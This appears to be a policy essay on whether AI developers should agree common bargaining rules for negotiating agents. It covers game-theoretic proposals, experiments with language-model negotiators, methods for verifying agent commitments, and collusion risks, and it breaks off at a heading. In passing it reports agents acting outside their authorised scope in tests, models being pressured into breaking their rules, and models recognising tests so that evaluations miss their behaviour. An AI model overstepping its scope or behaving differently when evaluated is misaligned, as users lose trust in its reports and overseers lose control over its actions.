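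A government can also separate enforcement from technical advice. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies. A new regulator would enforce them with significant penalties, and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The regulator would therefore have a source of advice other than the companies it regulates. The government hasn't published draft legislation, so it is too early to know whether this will work, and the announced requirements don't cover bargaining.

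Lack of will may be harder to fix. In May 2026, the White House invited AI company leaders to watch Trump sign an order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models, then called off the signing a few hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that an order disclaiming any mandatory authority "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". The White House issued a version on 2 June. By August it had a framework for the reviews but wouldn't publish it, according to Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). An unpublished bargaining rule would be nearly useless, because neither a hotel nor a traveller could find out what the other side's agent had to do.

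Even an authority with strong legal powers may leave an industry's rules alone for decades. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged investors fixed commissions, which kept brokers from competing on price. Congress gave the SEC power over those rates in 1934, but the SEC didn't abolish them until May 1975. The following month the Supreme Court ruled in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* that the antitrust laws hadn't applied to the fixed rates, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of supervising them.

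A public authority could give developers some of the legal certainty they want when they discuss how agents negotiate prices. But if the authority supervised developers as slowly as the SEC supervised commissions, it could protect a bad rule from challenge for decades. As a safeguard, any rule on dividing gains could expire after, say, three years unless the authority approved it again. Officials would then have to act to keep the rule, although they might renew a poor one if deals would start failing again without it.

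## The case for having no common rule

If agents could deal with one another well enough without common rules, neither a developers' association nor a public authority would need to write any. Some technology executives think each AI company should answer for its own systems, which would presumably include how its agents bargain. Some researchers have a more technical reason for doing without a rule, because they have designed agents that can avoid the worst failures without agreeing on what is fair.

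### Each company answers for its own agents

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, Mark Zuckerberg published his reply. He argued that AI companies already have a strong incentive to align their models: "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He also said that every company has the "responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than safety allows (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026), and that companies face "significant liability" for harm. His example was Meta's agent, Muse, which the company held back for several months without asking competitors to do the same.

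Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar argument that day at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. "Safety is an engineering problem," he said, according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'*. He wanted companies to move fast, but to "take a pause and make sure you get it right" if a product might be unsafe. ETV Bharat describes Meta as opposed to oversight by any private or public entity, which leaves little room for a common rule from anyone.

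Neither man was discussing how agents bargain, so extending their argument to interaction norms is an inference. The extended argument might be that developers don't need a committee to get their agents to deal well with one another. A traveller whose agent keeps failing to book rooms will switch to a competitor's, so developers already have a reason to build agents that close deals. They can also test their agents against rivals' public products and fix whatever goes wrong.

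That incentive mainly makes an agent loyal to its own user. If a hotel's agent insists on B and a traveller's agent insists on S, both users end up with nothing, even though both agents may be loyal. The traveller can't easily tell which agent was too stubborn. Liability may not help either, because neither developer has clearly done anything wrong. Meta could make Muse safer without other developers, but a developer acting alone can end a deadlock only by making its own agent give way.

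### Agents that can follow more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which would let agents give way selectively. These are strategies that can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. A norm here consists of a description of acceptable behaviour, a test for detecting departures from it, and a punishment for those departures.

In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich published an algorithm called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. An agent using it learns to cooperate by maximising a welfare function, and learns a way to punish a partner that seems to be cheating. But if its welfare function is the sum of the payoffs, the agent may mistake a partner with a different idea of fairness for a cheat.

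The adaptive version gives the agent a list of welfare functions instead of one:

1. The agent picks a formula from its list, at random or by preference, and acts on it.
2. If the other side's moves fit a different formula, the agent treats this as a disagreement about fairness and picks again from its list.
3. If the other side's moves look like cheating, the agent punishes them.

Suppose two agents play the concert game repeatedly. The buyer's agent always chooses S, while the seller's agent picks B or S at random and picks again after each mismatch. Each pick has an even chance of matching, so on average they lose one round before they agree, or about 5% of the possible gains over 20 rounds. With one-off hotel bookings, half the deals would fail unless the agents could try out several proposals before committing to one.

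### How well adaptive agents did

Stastny and colleagues ran experiments in four games. Two of them, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour, so both do best if each collects only coins of their own colour.

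The other two games, the repeated concert game and a version of the Coin Game, are bargaining problems. In this version of the Coin Game, two coins appear at once. The players must step on the "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the player of the matching colour can take the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin produces the largest total but benefits one player more. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the other player therefore sometimes gets to take a disagreement coin.

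Some agents learned with the tit-for-tat algorithm. Others used Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which an agent is not given a welfare function but considers how its behaviour will affect what its opponent learns. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately and scored each pair from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best result according to at least one of the welfare functions in the experiment.

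Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and much more when they had different ones. The table shows the average scores for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining version of the Coin Game.

| One player's welfare functions | Other player: sum only | Other player: inequality-averse only | Other player: both |
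|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

These scores are averages, so 0.12 means that the agents lost most of the possible gains, not that 88% of games failed. When the two players swapped formulas, the score was 0.92. The low score probably arose because the worse-off player took coins that its formula allowed and the other player punished it. The researchers did see agents punish moves that aimed at an impartial welfare function. With the formulas swapped, neither player would have claimed more than the other was willing to give.

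No pairing with at least one adaptive agent scored below 0.69. In the repeated concert game, adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no formula in common. But the agents were small networks playing simple games, and each knew the other's payoffs. The researchers also discarded some concert-game agents that were trained to maximise the sum but learned to choose S, so the results describe agents whose training had worked.

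### What flexibility costs

Adaptive agents are easy to exploit. If a seller's agent will accept either B or S and a buyer's agent insists on S, they will end up with S every time. The seller gets 2, although a more stubborn agent might have got 4.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. They assume that two agents following the same formula are in equilibrium, so neither gains by changing its behaviour. If one of them meets an agent with a different formula, each side gets at most the lower of the payoffs that the two formulas would give it. In the concert game, when the formulas differ, the seller can therefore get at most 2, its payoff under S, and the buyer at most 1, its payoff under B. An agent flexible enough to do better against other formulas gives its partners a way to exploit it.

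So competition might not favour flexible agents. Suppose two flexible agents toss a coin between B and S, which gives the seller 3 and the buyer 1.5 on average. A stubborn agent gets its favourite outcome from a flexible one, but two stubborn agents get nothing. If a share *y* of buyers' agents are stubborn, a seller expects 4(1 − *y*) from a stubborn agent and 2*y* + 3(1 − *y*) from a flexible one. The stubborn agent is better for the seller when *y* is below one third, and the same threshold applies to buyers. As long as more than two thirds of the agents on each side are flexible, developers can gain customers by making theirs stubborn.

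If exactly a third of the agents on each side were stubborn, one deal in nine would fail and nobody would gain by switching. But if slightly more sellers' agents became stubborn, buyers would do better with flexible agents, which would encourage more sellers to insist, until every deal followed B. A common rule would have emerged on its own, after some failed deals, but only because sellers held out longer.

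### Making a breakdown less costly

Agents could instead keep their demands and reduce the damage when those demands clash. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call this kind of change a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of simulated conflict. The agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated fight instead of having a real one.

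Suppose a tour operator cancels a block of hotel rooms, and the two sides' agents dispute a $10,000 deposit. If the agents fail to agree, the case goes to court, where each side pays $3,000 and the hotel has a 60% chance of winning the whole deposit. On average, the hotel would end up with $3,000 ($6,000 − $3,000) and the operator with $1,000 ($4,000 − $3,000).

Now suppose the agents agree in advance that, if talks fail, a program will simulate the case and award the deposit to the hotel with 60% probability. If running the program costs almost nothing, the hotel can expect $6,000 and the operator $4,000. Each is $3,000 better off, and they don't have to agree on who deserves the deposit.

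The agents do have to keep bargaining as if a breakdown still meant going to court. Facing a real lawsuit, the operator should accept any offer above $1,000. If it treated the simulation as its alternative, it would refuse anything below $4,000. A hotel that would have settled for $8,000 would then get less, so the change would no longer be safe. Under a safe Pareto improvement, agents that would have settled at $8,000 and $2,000 still do, and only the outcome of a breakdown changes.

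### When each side would sign up

Each side may still worry that the other will take advantage of its willingness to use the simulation. The operator might agree to the simulation and then demand more because failure would now do less harm. Or it might refuse to take part and demand more anyway.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) identifies conditions under which each side would sign up despite these worries. As in Tennenholtz's work, each side submits a program that can read the other's code. In the paper's example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 1 to the first user and 3 to the other. The third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite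 slot, the users don't meet.

The assistants could add a renegotiation step to their programs. Each program checks whether the other can also renegotiate, then works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result would be wasteful, each names a better outcome. If they name the same one, such as the third slot, they both choose it. Otherwise, they follow their original plans.

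Adding this step seems to carry no risk. If the other program can't renegotiate or names a different outcome, it responds just as it would have done without the offer. If it names the same outcome, both users gain. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result depends on four conditions:

- The programs can read each other's code exactly and make binding conditional commitments.
- Both sides know all the payoffs and choose their programs independently.
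- Each side is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.
- If two programs have the same expected payoff, each side prefers the one that renegotiates.

The condition about punishment is the most debatable. DiGiovanni and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would treat a program worse just for offering to renegotiate. But a seller might assume that agents that make such offers are generally more willing to concede, and demand more from all of them. DiGiovanni acknowledges this objection and lists it for investigation.

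A subtler worry is that the prospect of a simulation could raise the demand an agent makes before anyone renegotiates. Suppose the hotel's agent demands $7,000 whether or not the operator accepts the simulation. It isn't penalising the operator for accepting, but it might have demanded only $6,000 if it had known from the start that the operator would refuse. DiGiovanni leaves open whether an operator would accept a simulation on those terms.

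### Choosing the same improvement

The agents also have to choose the same improvement. If one assistant proposes the first slot and the other proposes the second, they still don't meet.

The deposit dispute has the same problem if the sides disagree about the odds. Suppose the hotel thinks it would have an 80% chance of winning in court, while the operator puts the hotel's chance at only 50%. The hotel expects $5,000 from a lawsuit and the operator expects $2,000. Both would prefer any simulation that gives the hotel between a 50% and an 80% chance of winning to a lawsuit, but the hotel wants 80% and the operator wants 50%.

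DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The sides have no reason to argue over the selection rule, because each can adjust its set to get the same result under a different rule. They still need to use the same rule, much as they would need to use the same programming language.

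Under similar assumptions about punishment, each side would then be willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum. Each side's minimum is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, the minimum is 1 for each user, which the third slot provides. In the concert game, it is 2 for the seller and 1 for the buyer, which is also the limit that Stastny and colleagues found for agents in equilibrium. A lottery with equal chances of B, S and no deal would produce these payoffs.

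That is better than a deadlock, but the total is only 3, compared with 4 under S and 5 under B. The agents may do better than the minimum, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the agents' beliefs can prevent this.

The guarantee is also more useful against disasters than against everyday waste. In the deposit dispute, letting the other side keep all $10,000 is an efficient outcome, so the guaranteed minimum is $0 for each side. Both already expect more than that in court, so the guarantee doesn't help them. If legal fees were $8,000 each, the hotel would expect to lose $2,000 and the operator $4,000 by going to court, and the guarantee would protect both. It is therefore best suited to the wars between powerful AI systems that worry Torges.

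The theory is unfinished. DiGiovanni writes that the algorithm behind the guarantee needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. He also asks whether the results hold when one side commits first, and whether agents could use safe Pareto improvements if they couldn't check exactly how their counterparts would have behaved in different circumstances.

### Whether mixed pairs fail more often

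If developers' different ideas of fairness already caused trouble, agents from different developers should fail to agree more often than two copies of the same agent. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Two agents shared a limited supply of resources, such as wood and stone, which each needed for private projects. Each could send up to five messages before they decided separately what to buy. If they tried to buy more of any resource than was available, both got nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each and varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. When the goals conflicted strongly, the most the two could earn together was about half the sum of what each could have earned alone. The table shows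 how often they tried to buy too much.

| Pair | Strong conflict | Mild conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini agents | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents | 30.0% | 14.4% | 6.3% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash agents | 38.8% | 32.5% | 16.3% |
| Claude and GPT | 10.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT and Qwen | 16.9% | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen and Claude | 29.4% | 16.9% | 7.5% |

Mixed pairs failed less often overall. Under strong conflict, they failed 19% of the time on average, against 30.5% for pairs of the same model. They also earned an average of 72.5% of the possible total, compared with 62.9% for same-model pairs. But they found the best joint plan less often, in 29% of rounds against 33%. Yao and colleagues suggest that agents that behave differently may find it easier to avoid interfering with each other.

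This result supports having no common rule, but the game hardly tests normative disagreement. The researchers gave both agents the same maximum reward and chose scenarios in which the best joint plan could favour either one. The game is therefore closer to the symmetrical concert game, where reasonable welfare functions agree, than to the choice between B and S. The models also tended to split resources equally even when another plan would have earned more. If models from different developers share that tendency, they may cooperate in balanced deals but still fail in lopsided ones.

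Under strong conflict, two copies of the same model bought too much in 30.5% of rounds when they could exchange messages, compared with 78% when they couldn't. Agents also usually recovered from failures, earning something in 83% of the rounds that followed one in which they had bought too much. A common message format and repeated dealings might therefore prevent many failures without any rule about fairness, although a traveller making a single booking would have only the messages to rely on.

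Experiments closer to the concert game are less encouraging, but they don't show that having different developers is the problem. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of the same model played one-round games without communicating, knowing that they were facing a copy. They did better than a standard game-theoretic benchmark in most two-player games, but in the concert type of game, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did worse.

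An earlier study by Akata and colleagues did pair different language models, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reports that they also coordinated poorly in this type of game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that coordination improved significantly when the researchers had a model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. A developer could add that step to its own agent without consulting anyone.

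Models may disagree more about how to respond to a breach. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments with the prisoner's dilemma in which Llama 2 readily forgave occasional defections, while GPT-4 stopped cooperating for good after one. If a seller missed one delivery, an agent that behaved like Llama 2 would order again, while one that behaved like GPT-4 wouldn't. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may not differ in this way.

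The evidence is thin because only one experiment, by Yao and colleagues, directly compares pairs of different models with pairs of the same model, and it used none of the strongest models of late 2026. Its results don't support the idea that agents from different developers already fail more often. They also don't show that these agents would work well together in a lopsided deal with real money at stake, where the theory predicts trouble.

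### What a consortium would still have to do

If norm-adaptive agents work outside simple games, developers won't have to choose between B and S. They will only need one formula in common. One developer's agent might accept the sum or the product of the payoffs, while another's might accept the smaller payoff or the product. The two agents could then settle on the product and toss a coin. A consortium could ask every member to include the product formula and let each company choose which others its agents accept.

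A developer that listed only its favourite formula would still benefit from everyone else's flexibility. Members could respond by making their agents flexible only towards agents that were flexible in return. They would need a reliable way to check what another agent had committed to, which is mostly a technical problem.

Safe Pareto improvements would need similar checks, a shared selection rule and, for simulated conflict, a simulation that both sides accept. The two sides could disagree about the simulation's odds. In the deposit dispute, raising the hotel's chance of winning from 50% to 80% would transfer an average of $3,000 from the operator to the hotel. If a consortium chose the odds, the operator could object that it had no say, just as the traveller could object to B.

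Developers could also make sure that their own rules don't accidentally block these methods. DiGiovanni gives the example of a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval. If no human were available, the ban might prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the AI's principal really cares about. A consortium could circulate a list of such conflicts without telling any member how its agents should bargain.

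Neither method would make agents honest. A seller's agent that falsely calls $65 its final offer is lying, not applying a different idea of fairness. A buyer who was promised that the folding bike would be held until Friday wants the bike rather than a simulated lawsuit. Agents would still need rules about final offers and promises, and someone would have to enforce them. The rest of the work would be more like writing a message format than deciding what is fair, so the Agentic AI Foundation might do it as well as the Frontier Model Forum.

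## Whether developers can make their agents keep a common rule

Every plan so far, including those that do without a common idea of fairness, assumes that agents will behave as their developers intend. To justify their claim to special expertise, developers must therefore be able to instil a rule in an agent and prove to the other side that they have done so. A hotel gains little from dealing with an agent that keeps its promises if it can't tell that agent from one that doesn't.

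### Instilling an exact bargaining rule

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents follow an unusually demanding rule, which was to adopt a surrogate goal that draws threats away from what the agent's principal cares about.

In one scenario, a fraudulent business directory threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing. Suppose spreading the rumours would cost the directory $100. The owner could make his agent care as much about stopping the directory from burning $100 of its own money as about stopping the rumours. The directory could then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost it the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refused and the directory burned the money, the restaurant would be unharmed.

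This works only if the agent treats the two threats alike. Suppose it gives in to 40% of threats to spread rumours. If it gave in to only 20% of threats to burn money, the directory would go back to threatening rumours. If it gave in to 60%, the owner would end up buying more listings than before. Even if the agent treats both threats equally, the directory has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money, so DiGiovanni describes agents that care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

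Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 drafted and the researchers corrected. Each had an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money and a threat to do something pointless, such as spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 decisions per threat to estimate how often an agent gave in. They compared the modified agent's response to the threat to burn money with the original agent's response to the ordinary threat.

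They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. For example, an agent with a surrogate goal shouldn't campaign against an art installation that burns banknotes. The table compares the three main methods.

| Method | How it works | Match between the two threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one | Much the worst | Just over 5% if the model reasons first, over 10% if it doesn't |
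| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples of the desired answers | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, then answer the translation | Close second | 1–5% |

The three-step method makes each request to the model separately. When the model decides whether to give in, it sees only the translated threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless. A version with a specially trained translator also did better than the simple prompt.

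The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these tests.

These results show that researchers can teach a model a precise and rather unnatural bargaining rule without doing much damage elsewhere. But the models were old, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. GPT-3.5 also refused so many translation requests that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Before the researchers adjusted their instructions, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones.

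The agents could also only give in or refuse. A real restaurant owner might respond to rumours with an advertising campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A rule for agents that bargain over many terms would also have to deal with responses that have no clear equivalent.

The experiment also weakens the argument that only developers can make agents follow such rules. Oesterheld and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and the three-step method only requires sending requests to a model, so a hotel chain could add it to its own agent. The developer's advantage is that it can build a rule into the model that thousands of such businesses use.

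### How well models follow written guidelines

Developers already try to make their models follow long written guidelines, and how well the models do so gives some idea of how well they would follow a common rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on guidelines from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each statement in the guidelines, it generated 20 prompts that might lead a model to break it.

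When each developer's own model judged the answers, Anthropic scored 81.6% on its own guidelines, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Google's score may be unfair because the test used rules written for Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind system. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post by Chan for the research group GovAI, says it is unclear whether those rules still apply to Google's models.

Some failures came from the wording of the guidelines. An OpenAI guideline on preventing imminent harm told models to offer disclaimers and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Judges would have similar trouble deciding whether an agent that insisted on B had obeyed an instruction to "bargain fairly".

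In OpenAI's test, newer models followed the company's guidelines more often than GPT-4o. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed them in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test used 596 short, everyday prompts and didn't cover agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores "particularly high" on adherence to the company's constitution. Both companies assessed their own models.

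Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, put models under more pressure. They tested rules that the models' developers state in strict terms, such as "must", in their guidelines, using prompts that ranged from a plain request to a deliberate attempt to make the model break the rule. Claude Haiku broke Anthropic's strict rules in none of 88 tests, and Claude Sonnet broke them in 3 of 87. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's in 58 of 160 (36%).

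GPT-4o is older than the guidelines in that test, so Rhodes and Singer also tested GPT-5.5, which is newer. GPT-5.5 broke strict rules in 31.7% of tests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o on the same prompts. The two Claude models broke OpenAI's rules less often than either, in 22% and 23% of tests.

These failure rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers' method sometimes dropped a rule's exceptions. They also vary by judge. When three models judged the same sample of GPT-4o's answers, the failure rates were 22.5%, 35% and 42.5%. The judges mostly agreed on which models were better, so the rankings are more reliable than the percentages.

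Bargaining probably resembles Rhodes and Singer's harder prompts more than OpenAI's everyday ones, since the other side often gains by talking an agent out of its rule. GPT-4o's overall compliance score was 21 points lower on adversarial requests than on plain ones, while the Claude models' scores hardly changed. It therefore seems possible to make a model resist pressure, but developers can't assume that theirs will.

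Rhodes and Singer also found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's guidelines better than other models do, after adjusting for how hard each guideline is to follow. Much of the measured compliance may therefore come from general good behaviour that most developers train for. That would help with a ban on lying, but less with B, because a well-behaved agent has no particular reason to choose B over S.

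### How reliable a rule has to be

A common rule can be useful even if agents sometimes break it, but not if they break it too often. Suppose each agent follows B with probability *r* and otherwise insists on S, independently of the other agent. Both choose B with probability *r*² and both choose S with probability (1 − *r*)²; otherwise the deal fails. The buyer's average payoff is *r*² + 2(1 − *r*)².

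In the earlier example, where half the deals failed without a common rule, buyers averaged 0.75. Buyers do better with the rule only if *r* is above five sixths, or about 83%. With *r* at 89%, a fifth of deals still fail, but buyers get 0.82. With *r* at 70%, they get only 0.67, because the rule has replaced many deals at S with deals at B without preventing enough failures. Sellers gain in both cases.

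The scores on general guidelines fall on both sides of that threshold. They don't measure how often agents would follow B, which is simpler than most guidelines, so they can't show whether buyers would gain. To find out, developers would have to test B itself, with agents from different companies bargaining against each other.

In 2026, agents from several developers also acted outside their authorised scope during tests, which is further evidence that writing a rule down doesn't ensure that agents will keep it.

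### Why the other side needs proof

Suppose a seller's agent will hold the folding bike until Friday only if the buyer's agent has committed to collecting it. Under the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating gives the seller 3 if the buyer's agent is telling the truth and 0 if it isn't, while refusing guarantees at least 1. The seller should therefore trust the buyer's agent only if the chance it is telling the truth is above one third.

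The agent's assurance doesn't raise that chance, because a dishonest agent can give the same assurance just as easily. A conditional commitment is therefore of little use unless the other side can check it. Surrogate goals have the same weakness. If the directory doesn't believe that the restaurant's agent cares about burning money, it will still threaten to spread rumours.

The check also has to happen before the agents commit themselves. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after making its own, they may discover too late that their demands add up to 120%. Each could promise to back down if it found a conflict, but then the other would have a reason to demand more.

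In program equilibrium, each side can read the other's code, but frontier developers usually keep their models' weights secret because a competitor could use them to copy the product. Even publishing the weights wouldn't be enough, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers whether an agent will keep a promise. Developers need some other way to prove what their agents will do.

### A small module that both sides can read

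A developer could move the commitment from the model into a short program that anyone can inspect. DiGiovanni mentions a similar possibility, in which an AI hands a negotiation to a subagent whose instructions others can audit. Cognizant's price-setting module is a simple example of such a program.

The Frontier Model Forum says in its June brief that ordinary software can impose fixed limits that an agent can't be persuaded to break, whereas training and AI-based filters only make bad behaviour less likely. A module that releases payment only when the bike changes hands is a fixed limit.

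The module's code shows how it turns reported limits into a price, but detecting a false report would take other evidence. In the earlier example, where Cognizant's module set a price of $955, the buyer's agent could report a ceiling of $940 instead of its true ceiling of $1,000. The price would fall to $925, saving the buyer $30.

The module also can't bind an agent that is free to ignore its result, so it must control the payment or the booking. The other side still has to know that the running code is the published code.

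### Proof of which program is running

Special hardware can provide that last assurance. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what it is running, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. The hotel's agent could check the traveller's agent in three steps:

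1. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the hardware maker vouches for.
3. The hotel's agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it already trusts.

The developer doesn't have to reveal the model's weights. The attestation could also cover the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. Chan cites an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok in July 2025, after which the chatbot made frequent antisemitic comments. With attestation, outsiders could have checked whether the prompt in use matched the published one.

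The two sides could also share a model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which each side submits its private information, and the hardware certifies that a particular model produced the result from exactly those inputs. A hotel and a traveller could use this to find a price without revealing their limits to each other. As with the readable module, either side could still submit a false limit.

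Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it behaves well. A model that bluffs in one deal out of ten will still have an accurate attestation. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an agent with a valid attestation can acquire new tools without anyone noticing. The traveller's agent might pass the hotel's check and then gain access to a program that cancels bookings whenever a cheaper room appears.

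Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative to special hardware. They show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its private details, but they are slow. *Trust, but verify* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which a proof for a single response from a fairly small model took 13 minutes. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* puts the time for a full proof at about two minutes per interaction. That might be acceptable for a large financial settlement, but the proofs for five messages about a hotel room would take ten minutes.

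Hardware attestation is closer to practical use. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates it "near-term" and estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement for it within two to three years. Google and Amazon already rent out suitable hardware, but they don't offer attestation through their main services for running AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a feature either, so a hotel can't yet get this proof from most of the agents it deals with.

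### Certification by an outside tester

An outside tester could instead have an agent bargain many times and certify how often it kept the rule. Unlike attestation, this provides evidence about the agent's behaviour, and the tester doesn't need to see the weights.

Some rules are much easier to test than others. A tester can check a ban on bluffing by looking for bluffs, but checking a surrogate goal requires showing that an agent gives in to two kinds of threat equally often. If the true rates were 50% and 55%, the tester would need roughly 1,600 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

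A certificate may also be weak evidence of how an agent will behave in real deals. Chan warns that as models get better at recognising their situation, testers may find it harder to bring out the behaviour they want to measure. The business using the agent can change the agent's instructions after the test, and the developer can replace the model.

Attestation can help detect when a developer has replaced a tested model with another. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs the test inside protected hardware and signs a record linking the model's fingerprint to its score. When a model later answers a user, the hardware can supply evidence that this is the same model that received the score. A hotel could then reject an agent whose developer had swapped in an untested version, but it would still be relying on the test to resemble an actual negotiation.

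### What a developer could offer alone

None of these methods strictly requires a developer consortium, though each works better if the two sides have agreed on something beforehand.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | What one developer can do alone | What the two sides must share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable module | How the program turns reports into a result | Whether the reports are honest and the published code is running | Publish the module and build its agent to use it | The same module, or compatible ones |
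| Attestation | Which program or model is running | Whether it behaves well and what tools it can reach | Run its agent on suitable hardware and offer proof to anyone | A way to read the proof and a reason to trust the hardware maker |
| Outside certification | How often the agent kept the rule in tests | Whether it does so in real deals | Hire a tester and publish the results | A comparable test and a tester that both trust |

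Attestation is the easiest for one developer to offer, because the other side only has to check the proof. The two sides may not need the same hardware, since *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol that lets protected environments on Intel and AMD processors verify each other without a shared trust system. A developer could therefore start without waiting for its competitors.

A developer might not want to use attestation, because it can slow a model down. Chan suggests that a developer might adopt a burdensome check only if it knows that others are trying to do the same. An association like the Frontier Model Forum could help its members adopt attestation together. A large customer or a regulator could also help bring this about by refusing agents that lack it.

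The parties to a deal must agree on the readable module, and an online marketplace could arrange this by requiring everyone to use the same module. The marketplace might be better placed than a developer to run the module, since it already handles the payment.

The case for a common body is strongest for certification. Chan notes that different developers' evaluations may not be comparable even when they claim to measure the same behaviour. In Rhodes and Singer's results, one model's overall compliance score varied by as much as 22 points depending on the judge. If one agent is certified at 90% and another at 80%, a hotel can't tell which is more reliable unless both took the same test and were graded by the same judge. A consortium could choose the test and the judge, but its members would then be deciding how strictly to grade their own agents.

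## Who would gain from rules written by members

Even agents that kept every rule perfectly could do harm, because a rule can help the parties who cooperate at someone else's expense.

### Cooperation at the buyer's expense

Suppose two shops' agents compete to sell an item to a buyer who values it at $10, and each shop pays $4 to supply it. If one agent asks for $9, the other can win the sale at $8.90, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $4. The buyer then gains about $6 and the shops almost nothing. If both agents follow a rule against undercutting and ask for $9, the buyer gains $1 and the shop that makes the sale gains $5.

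The total gain is $6 either way, so an agent that maximised the sum of everyone's payoffs would have no reason to prefer the lower price. The shops' agents have also cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma sense. At $9, each shop has an even chance of the sale and expects to gain $2.50, but either agent could have won the sale for certain and gained $4.90 by cutting its price to $8.90.

Higher prices can also reduce the combined gains of shops and buyers. A second buyer who values the item at $7 would gain $3 at a price of $4 but would buy nothing at $9. The rule would then give the shops $5 and cost the two buyers $8.

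A consortium is unlikely to openly propose a rule against undercutting. Lee (2026) notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that antitrust law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion. A written rule could supply that agreement. A norm against "destructive price wars" would sound more reasonable but might have much the same effect.

### How language models set prices

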